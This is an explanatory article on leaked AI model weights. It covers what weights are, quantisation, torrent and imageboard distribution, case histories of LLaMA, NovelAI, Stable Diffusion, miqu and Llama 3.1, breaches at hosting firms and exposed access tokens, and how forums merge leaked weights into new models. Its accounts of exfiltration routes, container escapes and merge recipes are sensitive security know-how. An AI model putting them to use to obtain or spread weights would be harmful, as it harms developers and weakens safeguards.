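# Leaked AI model weights: how they get out, how forums spread them, and how developers protect them

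## What is a leaked AI model?

A leaked AI model is one whose weights someone has posted publicly without the developer's permission. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and suitable software can run the model on their own machine. The best-known case is LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. Someone posted its weights as a torrent on the forum 4chan in March 2023, a week after Meta announced it.

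The word "leak" comes from leaked documents and is a little misleading here, because leaked weights are a company's working product rather than information about the company, such as a leaked memo would contain.

### Weights, checkpoints and copies

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, multiplies those numbers by its weights, passes the results through many layers of similar arithmetic, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, over a trillion or more tokens of existing text, until the model predicts the next token well, and after that the weights stay fixed.

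*LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) gives the dimensions of Meta's models, which explain why they have so many weights. The largest version has 80 layers and represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. In this design, each layer has about 12 × 8,192² weights, or 805 million, so the 80 layers have about 64.4 billion. The full model has 65.2 billion, and most of the remaining weights are in the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back.

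Training software saves the weights to disk at intervals so that a crash doesn't erase weeks of work. Each save is called a checkpoint, and the finished model is the last checkpoint the developer decided to keep. A leaked checkpoint can therefore be an early or unfinished version. Training a model also takes more memory than running it. The venture-capital firm a16z counts an additional 8 bytes per weight for training at 32-bit precision.

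A copy of a model's weights works as well as the original, because the same numbers put through the same arithmetic give the same probabilities. A developer with a popular model already runs identical copies on many machines. The copier doesn't get anything the developer has built around the weights, such as filters on questions and answers. The copier also needs the architecture, meaning the plan of which numbers to multiply by which. According to RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights, a holder of stolen weights still lacks only two things, the architecture and the computing power to run the model, and the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. Meta had published the code for running LLaMA and restricted only the weights, so nobody had to guess its architecture.

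### Millions to make, hours to download

Touvron and colleagues trained the 65-billion-weight LLaMA on 2,048 of Nvidia's A100 data-centre chips for about 21 days, or 1,022,362 chip-hours. Newsio's *ChatGPT and generative AI are booming but the costs can be extraordinary* (2023) put the cost of that run at over $2.4 million at Amazon's cloud rates. That figure excludes the smaller versions and all the experiments. The researchers estimate that they used the 2,048 chips for around five months in total, which would cost roughly $15 million at the same hourly rate, excluding salaries.

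Later models cost far more to train. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimated from 45 leading models that costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year. Epoch AI now puts that factor at 3.5.

Someone who copies the weights pays none of this. Downloading the largest LLaMA model takes about three hours over a 100-megabit home connection. Running a model also costs little. RAND estimates that a model of GPT-4's class costs less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words.

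Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, or 2 bytes, so a model with 65 billion weights takes up 130 GB. At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, the same model needs about 33 GB, which fits easily on an ordinary home computer.

| LLaMA version | Weights | At 16 bits each | At 8 bits each | At 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 billion | 13 GB | 7 GB | 3.4 GB |
| 13B | 13.0 billion | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |
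| 33B | 32.5 billion | 65 GB | 33 GB | 16 GB |
| 65B | 65.2 billion | 130 GB | 65 GB | 33 GB |

Quantisation means storing each weight in fewer bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values but four bits only 16, so the software has to round. A common scheme divides the weights into small blocks and places 16 evenly spaced steps across the range of values in each block. It then replaces each weight with the number of the nearest step. If the steps are 0.02 apart, a weight of 0.0473 becomes 0.04, and the remaining 0.0073 is permanently lost. The file must also record the scale of each block, so real files are a little larger than the table shows. One 16-bit scale for every 32 weights brings the average to 4.5 bits per weight and the largest LLaMA to about 37 GB.

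A quantised model still works because the rounding errors are small and partly cancel over thousands of multiplications. It loses some quality, and loses more with fewer bits. Far more people can use a quantised copy than a full-size one, though only the full-size copy is exactly the developer's model.

Memory is a tighter constraint than disk space. To answer at a usable speed, a computer has to hold the weights in working memory, preferably that of a graphics chip (GPU). The largest LLaMA does not fit on a single 80 GB A100 at 16 bits per weight, but at 4 bits it fits on a 48 GB GPU, where it can also be fine-tuned, or trained further for a new purpose. *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models*, a 2025 survey, describes a method called QLoRA, which leaves the 4-bit weights unchanged and trains a small add-on alongside them. The survey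 reports that fine-tuning a 65-billion-weight model this way takes about 24 hours on one such GPU.

Smaller models need less hardware. Touvron and colleagues ran the 13-billion-weight LLaMA on a single older V100 chip, and it beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times its size, on most of their benchmarks. By contrast, the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 (2024) has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 GB at 16 bits each and about 200 GB at 4 bits. RAND assumes that frontier models, the most capable of their day, reach terabytes, and says this helps defenders because a copy that large is easier to notice while it is being stolen.

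### Three ways to offer a model

How a model can leak depends on how its developer offers it. Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and give access only through a website or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send questions and receive answers. These developers can watch for misuse, tighten the filters and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives the example of Anthropic, which banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Such a model can leak only if somebody gets the weights off those servers or the developer exposes them by mistake.

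In a gated release, the developer sends the weights only to approved applicants or customers. Meta released the first LLaMA this way, approving researchers case by case under a non-commercial licence. Each recipient has a complete working copy and could leak it, so the risk grows with every approval. The developer can rely only on the licence and each recipient's care to prevent a leak.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did from Llama 2 (July 2023) onwards, so such a model can leak only before its release date. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, described an open-weight model to CBS News as a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with". The developer cannot see what happens on the user's own hardware, and users can strip out the safeguards. Open weights differ from open source, which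 concerns the code, and the licence may still forbid some uses. RAND points out that securing any particular copy has no value once the weights are public.

### Torrents, magnet links and imageboards

Giving 130 GB to thousands of strangers takes a great deal of bandwidth, and an ordinary file host can delete the file when the owner complains. Torrents ease both problems. BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen designed in 2001, cuts a file into pieces, and everyone who is downloading the file also uploads the pieces they already have. In principle, the first uploader needs to send out only one full copy. People who keep uploading once they have the whole file are seeding. The file remains available as long as the people connected hold all the pieces between them, but many torrents stop working when interest fades. Participants can usually see each other's internet addresses.

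A magnet link is a short string of text that identifies a torrent by a hash, a digest that software computes from the contents. Unlike an ordinary web link, which breaks when the host removes the file, a magnet link gives no location. The downloader's software uses the hash to look for other people who have the file, then checks that each piece has arrived unaltered. No website has to store the weights, and the string fits in a forum post.

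Imageboards are forums where people post pictures and text without registering. For *4chan and /b/* (2011), Bernstein, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues collected 5.6 million posts over two weeks in 2010 from the busiest board on 4chan, the most popular English-language imageboard. A new thread there starts at the top of the first page, sinks as others arrive, and returns to the top when somebody replies. The site deletes it when it drops off the bottom of the fifteenth page. The median thread lasted 3.9 minutes and the longest 6.2 hours, and over 90% of posts carried no name. These figures are old and come from an exceptionally fast board, and threads on quieter boards last longer. But the design suits leakers because they have no account for the site to suspend, and deleting the thread changes little once a few readers have copied the magnet link.

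### Events that resemble a leak

People also use "leak" loosely for several other events, which are easiest to tell apart by what the outsider obtains.

A source code leak gives outsiders programs, such as those used to train the model or run the product around it. Competitors may learn a lot from this code, but they can't use it to run the model without the data and computing power to train it again. RAND considers a model's architecture harder to keep secret than its weights, because many employees need to know it and it is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take elsewhere.

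An intruder with a stolen password or API key can ask a hosted model questions, possibly many, at somebody else's expense, but does not obtain the weights. The intruder loses access when the developer cancels the stolen credentials.

Stolen weights are in the wrong hands, but they have not leaked unless someone makes them public. A foreign intelligence service or a rival company would have every reason to keep its theft secret, and the developer might never find out, so known cases are a poor guide to how often theft happens. A leak can also happen without theft, as when a researcher who receives weights in a gated release posts them publicly. Such a leak gives the model to everybody, including people who could never have stolen it, whereas a secret theft gives it only to one group that was capable of taking it.

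Distillation means training a new model on another model's answers. Somebody sends the first model a large number of questions and uses the answers as training text. The new model has its own weights and may be much smaller than the original. Developers do this with their own models (Meta used its very large Behemoth to help train Llama 4 Maverick), but it becomes contentious when the original belongs to someone else. In 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by taking the weights of the smallest LLaMA and training them further on answers from an OpenAI model, whose own weights never left OpenAI. RAND includes "mimicry" alongside theft and copying in the scope of its study, which is sensible for a security team that worries about losing a capability by any route. Still, imitating a model takes some training and reproduces the original imperfectly, whereas a copy of the weights is exact.

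### Why nobody can take a leak back

A developer cannot disable leaked weights, because a person can run them at home without contacting a server. A stolen password, by contrast, becomes worthless when its owner changes it, because the server then rejects the old one. If the developer trains new weights, the old ones still work. The developer also cannot repair the copies. If it finds a dangerous flaw in its hosted model, it can add a filter the same day, but everyone who has already downloaded the weights keeps the flawed version, and may prefer it.

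To undo a leak, the developer would have to erase every copy, including those on private disks, because any remaining copy could be copied and shared again. RAND therefore calls such leaks irreversible. In 2024, it counted at least one leaked model, and arguably two, that had been among the most capable of their time.

A leak matters most while the leaked model is still ahead of the models that developers give away. In early 2023, the largest LLaMA was competitive with the best language models. Anyone can now legitimately download much stronger open-weight models. One of these is Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, which says the model still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

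## Which models have leaked, and how did each get out?

Six well-known models leaked between August 2022 and July 2024: three image generators and three text generators. Someone the developer had given access to leaked LLaMA and Mistral's miqu-1-70b, and the same is probably true of Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9. An intruder took NovelAI's models from the company's own systems, and nobody has established the source of the Llama 3.1 leak. The LLaMA leak is the best documented of the six, because an outsider who helped spread the model has described how the download worked.

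### LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and took applications for the weights through an online form. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta invited academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories around the world to apply. Meta said the non-commercial licence would "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

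Meta wanted outsiders to study the models. In its announcement, which The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* quotes, the company argued that the cost of training and running large language models kept most researchers from using them, which held back work on bias, toxicity and misinformation. Meta could hardly support that research by sharing the models with only a few people.

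Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, described the download process in an interview with The Verge and published the transcript on GitHub under the name shawwn. Meta reviewed each application for LLaMA and sent successful applicants a download link. Presser started downloading the torrent from 4chan, which was going to take more than 16 hours. While he waited, he found a working link to Meta's own server in one of the files that had already arrived. Meta had sent the link to the person who leaked the models, who apparently left it in the torrent by accident.

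The weights downloaded from the link at 220 megabytes a second, and Presser was experimenting with LLaMA within about half an hour. His account is plausible, since all four model sizes together take up about 235 GB at 16 bits per weight, which would take 18 minutes to download at that speed. His account also shows that although Meta chose carefully who received a link, the link worked for anyone who had it.

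Presser told his followers about the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours, though the torrent did not depend on it. He then spent 90 minutes uploading his copy to a commercial storage service that did not charge for downloads. Such charges normally make it expensive to give away a file this large. More than 140,000 people saw his announcement, and he assumes that thousands downloaded the models.

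Accounts date the first post of LLaMA's weights to either 2 or 3 March 2023. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) says a user called "llamanon" posted the torrent on 4chan's technology board on Thursday 2 March, at about 9:45 pm IST (presumably Indian time). The post went into a long-running thread about chatbots. The Verge gives the date as 3 March, and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* also says Friday. If Tech Newsday has the hour right, time zones do not explain the difference, because it was still Thursday in Europe and America. Perhaps the post went up on Thursday and most people noticed it on Friday, when the link also reached GitHub.

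The sources also disagree about what the first torrent contained. Tech Newsday lists only the smallest and largest models, 7B and 65B. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the torrent contained the entire package, but it relies on The Verge, whose article does not list the contents. Tech Newsday's more specific account is therefore more likely to be correct. The difference soon stopped mattering because several torrents were circulating by the time CyberScoop reported the leak.

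Anyone can propose a change to a public GitHub project by opening a pull request, which the owner may accept or refuse. On 3 March someone opened a pull request on Meta's LLaMA project, asking the company to add the torrent's magnet link to its documentation. Analytics India Magazine reports that the request also included the link to Meta's application form, seemingly as a dig at the application process. A second pull request linked to further copies. Everyone can read the pull requests on a public project, so the links could spread whether or not Meta accepted them.

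Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, compared the files in the "LLaMA" torrent with the version Meta was distributing and told The Verge that they matched. Presser's discovery supports this, because the link to Meta's server in the torrent probably came from an approved applicant's download.

Meta never quite confirmed the leak. It refused to discuss the files' authenticity or origin with The Verge. In a statement to Vice that did not deny the leak, a spokesperson conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) reported that the company also said it would continue its open research practices. Within days, however, Meta was sending takedown requests that called copies of the model an unauthorised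 distribution of its property, which it would have had little reason to do if the files were not its own.

Llamanon's identity is still unknown, and the name was only what the poster typed in. Analytics India Magazine reports that the leaker left in the model a unique identifier that Meta had included to identify leakers. This was probably the download link that Presser found, which would mean the identifier was in a file that came with the weights, not in the weights themselves.

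Presser, an outsider, guesses that Meta generated a separate link for each applicant and could look up the one in the torrent, and that the leaker probably didn't work for Meta. Even a successful search would only have identified the applicant who received the link, and that person could have passed it to someone else or lost control of an email account. Meta has not publicly named anyone, so the leaker's employer and motive are unknown.

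### Stable Diffusion, NovelAI and SDXL

Vice called LLaMA the first proprietary model from a major technology company to leak. Image generators from smaller companies had already leaked.

The weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns written descriptions into pictures, appeared on 4chan before their public release. Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway developed the model with computing power from Stability AI, a London start-up. Stability AI announced on 10 August 2022 that researchers could apply for the weights, and it released them to everyone on 22 August. Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, acknowledged the leak and called it unfortunate. The leaker was never publicly identified, but approved researchers were the main group of outsiders with copies, so one of them is the most likely source. The main file was only about 4 GB, small enough to share in minutes.

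NovelAI, by contrast, had no plans to share its weights with anyone. The company sells subscriptions to an AI writing service, and in early October 2022 it added an anime image generator based on Stable Diffusion. On 7 October it announced that an intruder had got into its GitHub account and other repositories the day before. A torrent containing source code and the image models' weights then appeared on 4chan.

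NovelAI's leak is the only one of the six with a confirmed break-in. The company acknowledged the breach and the loss of proprietary software, but it did not publicly explain how the intruder got in. An image generator starts from random noise, which the user can fix by choosing a number called a seed. People who ran the leaked model with the same seed, description and settings as NovelAI's paying customers got nearly identical pictures.

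On 22 June 2023, Stability AI announced SDXL 0.9, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion. It soon ran another gated release, offering the weights to approved researchers on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish and download models. Torrents were circulating by early July. It is unclear who made the first one or where it appeared, though the timing again suggests an approved applicant did it. The company released version 1.0 to everyone on 26 July, about three weeks after the unfinished version leaked.

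A developer can also call a release a leak when it isn't one. On 20 October 2022, Runway published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked the site to remove it, calling it a leak of Stability AI's intellectual property. Runway replied that it had helped create the model and was entitled to publish it, and Stability AI withdrew the request.

### miqu-1-70b

On 28 January 2024 a user called "miqudev" uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. The uploader did not say who had made it. People who tried the model noticed that it used the same prompt format as models from Mistral, a French AI company. They also found that its answers resembled those of Mistral Medium, which Mistral offered only through its API. Some guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised".

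A few days later, Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed on X that the testers had identified the right company. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of Mistral's early-access customers had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. According to Mensch, Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers.

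The Mistral leak is the only one of the six in which the developer has publicly said what kind of person was responsible. Mistral gave its files to companies, whereas Meta gave LLaMA to individual researchers it had approved. A company can be sued for breaking a contract, but one employee with access can still upload the files.

Only quantised versions of miqu leaked. The largest used a little over 5 bits per weight and took up just under 50 GB. Hobbyists later converted it to a 16-bit format, which is more convenient for further training, but the conversion could not restore the precision lost in rounding, so Mistral still had a better copy than anyone who downloaded the leak. Meta had no such advantage after the LLaMA leak, because it had sent applicants the unquantised weights.

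### Early copies of open-weight models

Meta planned to publish Llama 3.1, including its 405-billion-parameter version, on 23 July 2024. A torrent of the largest model appeared on 4chan a day early, and a copy was briefly on Hugging Face. The torrent was roughly 800 GB, about the right size for the full 16-bit weights. Once Meta released the official files, anyone could compare the torrent with them.

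Nobody has publicly established who uploaded this copy. Meta had arranged for cloud companies and other partners to offer the model from release day, so several of them probably had the weights in advance, and one could have leaked them. A Meta employee could also have leaked them, or someone preparing the launch could have made the files visible too soon.

OpenAI had a similar problem in 2025, although usable weights probably didn't get out. A few days before the company published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August, Hugging Face users noticed pages for models with those names under unfamiliar accounts. The pages soon disappeared, but screenshots and a configuration file spread afterwards. A configuration file lists a model's dimensions, such as the number of layers, so it reveals much of the architecture, but nobody can run a model from it. The pages look like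 launch preparations made public by mistake.

These early copies harmed the developers less than the other leaks did, since they were about to give the weights away anyway. But they suggest that a model may be stored in several places before its release, including on systems the developer doesn't run.

No further comparably prominent public leak seems to have occurred between August 2025 and mid-November 2026. In other incidents, outsiders reached private weights, or could have, but there is no known public posting of those weights.

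### Fireworks AI and its customers' weights

Fireworks AI is a US company that runs and trains AI models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026, it discovered that someone was using its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the company's two bulletins about the incident. In the first, Fireworks disclosed that the intruder had reached API keys and access tokens that a limited number of customers had stored to test their models. At that stage, the company had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models, datasets, training data or the questions and answers passing through its service.

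Fireworks revised this on 9 November, after the security firm Palo Alto Networks had helped it investigate. It now reported that the early October breach had also affected account and billing information. For a limited set of accounts, the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). David describes the "incomplete models" as incomplete model weights.

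"Incomplete" could mean that the intruder reached only some of a model's files, in which case the weights may be useless, because the software needs all the layers to produce an answer. It could also mean that the intruder reached a checkpoint from an unfinished training run, which would work, but less well than the final version. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the second bulletin, uses a word that means "unfinished", which favours the second reading, but this may only be the translator's choice.

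It is also unclear whether anyone copied the weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes account information and secrets as stolen, but the company's wording about the models shows only that the breach affected them. Fireworks has not publicly named the customers whose models were involved, and there is no known public posting of the weights.

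A second intrusion followed on 24 October. Attackers had compromised an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and used it to reach the company's development systems and run a program. This intrusion affected more customer data. Claims Journal reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that the breach included tens of thousands of files, some with customer data. According to 杨, Fireworks detected this intrusion the same day and has seen no successful attack on its customer-facing systems since 25 October. It also replaced credentials, removed excessive permissions and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves.

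Fireworks links the early October attack to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, so the intruders were probably not looking for weights. In this business, known as LLMjacking, the owner of the stolen key is billed for the buyer's use of the model.

Fireworks was one of many targets that autumn. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted at least 14 AI platforms that reported incidents between October and early November, but found no common vulnerability and too little evidence to blame a single group. Wiz tracked keys stolen from two companies and found that someone tested each with a single query within 30 minutes of the theft. Heavy use began days later, with about 800,000 calls in 30 hours on one company's key and 1.7 million in 13 hours on the other's. The charges on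 the two keys totaled more than $100,000 at list prices.

Criminals can easily sell a working key to a popular model, but presumably few people would buy an unknown customer's half-trained model. Criminals who find weights may therefore have been looking for something easier to sell, and may have no reason to publish the weights. That would also explain why this kind of breach leaves no trace on forums.

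### Weak points at companies that host models

The Fireworks case had a precedent in security research. Wiz spent about a year testing Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, which store or run other people's models. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how the researchers got into all three. These services run many customers' models on shared machines and separate them with software barriers called containers. The researchers uploaded their own models containing malicious code, broke out of their containers and reached other customers' material.

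Hillai Ben-Sasson, one of the researchers, said they had accessed millions of confidential items, including models, datasets and code. The researchers reported the flaws to the companies, which fixed them. The tests show that outsiders could have taken private weights from these services without attacking the developers, but not that anyone did.

An attacker may not need to break in, because programmers sometimes publish code that contains access tokens, the long strings that software usually uses as passwords on sites such as Hugging Face. In December 2023 the security company Lasso found more than 1,600 exposed Hugging Face tokens on that site and on GitHub, including tokens that put Microsoft and Google at risk, according to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*.

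A token carries some or all of its owner's permissions. If the owner can download a private model, a stranger with the token may be able to download it too, and the site's records will show it as an ordinary download by an authorised user. Lasso counted exposed tokens, but there is no comparable count of the private models that people have copied with them.

At the end of May 2024, Hugging Face announced that someone might have gained access to secrets stored on Spaces, the part of its site where users run demonstrations of their models. The company revoked the Hugging Face tokens among them, notified the affected users and recommended a newer kind of token that its owner can restrict to particular tasks. It did not disclose how many users were affected or whether anyone had used the tokens to copy models.

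Some exposed keys let outsiders use a model without giving them its weights. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI published such a key on GitHub. The key worked for at least 60 private or specially trained models, including unreleased versions of the Grok chatbot and models apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. The security company GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. The outsiders who used Anthropic's Claude Mythos without authorisation in 2026 also had access to the model but not to its weights.

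Developers also expose data by setting the wrong permissions on cloud storage. In 2023 Wiz found that Microsoft researchers had published a link for downloading some open-source image-recognition models. The link should have opened only the folder with those models, but it opened the whole storage account, which held 38 terabytes of data, including backups of two employees' computers with passwords and private keys. The link also let visitors change or delete files, so an attacker could have replaced the models with altered ones. Microsoft cancelled the link after Wiz reported it. The models were already public, but the same mistake in an account that held private weights would have exposed them to anyone with the link.

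### Which routes recur?

| Date | Model | Who held copies | Route | First known posting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion, research version | Its developers and approved researchers | Probably an approved researcher | 4chan |
| October 2022 | NovelAI's image models | NovelAI | Intrusion | 4chan |
| 2 or 3 March 2023 | LLaMA | Meta and approved applicants | An approved applicant's download link | 4chan |
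| July 2023 | SDXL 0.9 | Stability AI and approved researchers | Probably an approved researcher | Unclear |
| 28 January 2024 | miqu-1-70b | Mistral and early-access customers | A customer's employee | Hugging Face, with a link on 4chan |
| 22 July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta and probably its launch partners | Unknown | 4chan, with a brief copy on Hugging Face |
| About 1 August 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss models (weights not confirmed) | OpenAI and probably its launch partners | Probably pages made public too early | Hugging Face |
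| October 2026 | Models of Fireworks AI's customers (incomplete) | The customers and Fireworks AI | Intrusion with internal credentials | None known |

Models leak most often when a recipient passes on a copy that the developer supplied. This probably accounts for four of the six public leaks, although only Mistral has confirmed that its model leaked this way. Better server security would not have prevented these leaks, because nobody had to attack the developer's servers, but sharing the weights with fewer people or making each copy traceable might have. Intrusion accounts for one public leak and for the Fireworks incident.

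The first known postings of at least four of the six models were on 4chan, and a link to miqu appeared there on the day it was uploaded. This may reflect where people look for leaks more than where leaks happen. A model posted on an obscure forum or under an unfamiliar name could easily go unnoticed. If miqu had been mediocre, fewer people would have tried to find out where it came from.

The known cases are a reasonable guide to what can go wrong in a gated release, but a much weaker guide to secret theft from a developer's own servers. Even Fireworks, which had detected its intruder, took about a month to report that model weights were involved. On 7 November, two days before the company's correction, Infobae was still reporting no evidence of access to models.

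There is also no count of the models that developers have shared privately without a leak, so nobody can calculate a leak rate from these cases. None of the six is a flagship model that a leading developer kept entirely on its own servers, such as GPT-4 or Claude. The public record doesn't show whether those developers protected their weights well or whether someone took the weights and had good reasons to keep quiet.

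## What do 4chan and other forums do with a leaked model?

Forum users help other people find and run a leaked model. They copy the files, check that they are genuine, write instructions, shrink the weights to run on home computers and upload copies to sites that last longer than a 4chan thread. They also combine the weights with those of other models, and the combined models circulate under names that don't reveal the leak. News of a leak often appears first on 4chan, but much of the later work happens on GitHub, Hugging Face, Civitai, Reddit and Discord.

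### From a thread to a working model

Threads on 4chan soon disappear, so people with a shared interest keep a "general", a thread that somebody restarts whenever the old one fills up. Llamanon posted LLaMA in the technology board's AI Chatbot General, according to Analytics India Magazine. The people reading that thread already wanted to run chatbots, and some of them knew how. A leaker who posts there doesn't need followers or a reputation, because readers can test the files themselves.

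*It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of communities that make sexual images of people without their consent, followed a 4chan group that used one such thread. Whenever the thread reached the site's post limit, members started another. The sample runs from 9 June until 21 November, when the group moved to a board that the researchers' archive site did not cover. Outside archives preserve some of what 4chan deletes, but they have gaps.

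After someone posts a leaked model, downloaders keep the torrent available by seeding it. The torrent's hash check proves that they have the same files as the first uploader, but not that the first uploader had the real model. An engineer could compare the LLaMA torrent with Meta's own files, but people with NovelAI's files could only compare generated pictures.

They also adjusted their software to match NovelAI's pictures more closely. Many of them ran image models with Stable Diffusion web UI, a free program by a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111 that replaces typed commands with buttons and sliders in a browser. According to a log on novelai.dev, a Chinese community guide, the program had a new setting by 11 October 2022, four days after NovelAI announced the break-in. Changing it to 31337 brought the pictures closer to those from NovelAI's own service.

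AUTOMATIC1111 also added support for hypernetworks, small add-on networks that alter a model's style, which let the program work with more of the leaked files. Emad Mostaque of Stability AI accused the developer of stealing code, which the developer denied. By 13 October, r/StableDiffusion, the main Reddit forum for the model, had dropped the program from its pinned guide. The program remained available, and according to the log, a new version could run on a graphics card with only 4 GB of memory.

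People who download leaked models also take risks. Most image models in 2022 came in a file format that could hide a program, which would run when somebody loaded the weights. Hugging Face introduced a safer format that year, safetensors, which stores only the numbers. The web program also had a flaw that let outsiders run commands on a user's computer. The log on novelai.dev has an entry about the flaw from 14 October, with a note that a new version fixed it and advice to set a password.

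Because threads soon vanish, users write guides for beginners on sites such as Rentry, where anyone can publish a page of text without an account, and link to them from each new thread. One of these guides, *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, answers at least 30 questions about a later NovelAI model available only to subscribers, including how it differs from the leaked one. The guide mentions a report from September 2024, so the leaked model was still a familiar reference point almost two years after the leak.

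LLaMA was harder to run than an image model because it needed more memory. Within days of the leak, Vice reported that 4chan members claimed to be running it on their own machines. On 10 March 2023, a week after the leak, Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that ran 4-bit versions of LLaMA on an ordinary laptop. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Simon Willison compared this with the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an image model that hobbyists had taken up. He expected LLaMA to remain mostly a proof that home computers could run such models, unless Meta relaxed the licence.

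### How merging works

The simplest merge is a weighted average. If a weight is 0.04 in one model and 0.10 in another, a merge that takes 70% of the first and 30% of the second sets it to 0.058. The software repeats this for every weight. Both models need the same architecture, and the method usually works only if they descend from a common ancestor, since otherwise weights at the same position in the two files have unrelated functions. Stable Diffusion gave hobbyists that common ancestor. Merging needs no training data and takes minutes on a home computer.

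Hobbyists can also enlarge a language model by repeating its layers. According to the description of *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, its maker interleaved layers of the leaked Mistral model with copies of themselves, which increased it from 80 layers to 120 and from 70 billion weights to 103 billion. The same page lists a 120-billion-weight version and another, miquliz, that combines miqu with a different model. Other users then quantised the enlarged model to several sizes. All these names contain "miqu", so anyone who knows about the leak can recognise the family, whereas NovelAI's model is much harder to trace.

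### From NovelAI to Anything V3

Anything V3 is an anime image model that became popular in late 2022, soon after the NovelAI leak. Its creator explained its history in the original description of *anything v5*, a later version that somebody re-uploaded to Hugging Face. The name began as a joke among the writers of a Chinese collection of prompts. Version 1 combined every anime model the creator could find at the time, and versions 2.1 and 3 used only some of them.

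The creator uploaded the early versions only to Baidu Netdisk, a Chinese file-storage service. The creator discovered that other people had already spread the model to several large platforms after an acquaintance in a chat group asked whether the model in the news was theirs. Someone else put it on Hugging Face with the creator's permission, and Linaqruf's *anything-v3.0* is still listed there.

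The creator never names NovelAI's model as an ingredient, but it was the most prominent anime model in circulation, so a merge of everything available very likely included it. The creator also warns in the description that a variant called V3.2++ has a different base and works badly with adapters (small files of changes to a checkpoint) made for NovelAI's model and its descendants, and recommends V5 for those adapters. An adapter works best on the model it was trained on or a close relative, so this suggests that the main Anything line is related to NovelAI's model.

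Others have made the accusation outright, with weaker evidence. In the Hugging Face discussion *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* (the title alleges copyright infringement), an anonymous user cited two complaints that NovelAI's parent company, Anlatan, had sent to Google on 12 November 2022. The complaints concerned online notebooks that distributed the leaked checkpoints, and the text quoted in the discussion doesn't mention Anything V3. The user also claimed that Anything V3's publisher had confessed, but quoted no confession. Replies dismissed the accusation as spam.

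Comparing the weights would give better evidence. Hobbyists had a tool for this, *ASimilarityCalculatior*, which Lepsoni and RcINS published. Any such comparison would have to allow for the similarity that all these models share because they descend from Stable Diffusion. Anything V3 probably contains NovelAI's weights, but this is an inference from only the creator's account and the adapter clue.

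The evidence is much firmer for the next generation of models. *OrangeMixs*, a collection of merged models on Hugging Face, includes three versions of AbyssOrangeMix2, and its maker published the recipe for each. The general version combines Anything V3 with a more realistic model called BasilMix. The recipe sets a separate proportion for each of the 25 blocks in the main part of a Stable Diffusion model. Seven blocks come unchanged from Anything V3, eight come from BasilMix, and the other ten are blends. If Anything V3 contains NovelAI's weights, this version does too.

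The second version, for sexual images, uses NovelAI's files directly:

new model = general version + 0.3 × (NovelAI's full model − NovelAI's safe-for-work model)

The subtraction isolates what the full model learned that the restricted one did not, and the recipe adds 30% of that difference. The maker's admission is the best evidence in the whole lineage because it is first-hand and specific. It names both NovelAI files and gives a checksum for each, so anyone with the leaked files could confirm which ones the recipe uses. Someone with all the ingredients could also repeat the merge and compare the result.

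The third version starts from the second, adds 30% of another sexual-image model and subtracts 30% of NovelAI's full model. That subtraction exactly cancels the full model's earlier contribution, although the safe-for-work model remains in the sum. A list of the models used therefore doesn't show how much of each is left.

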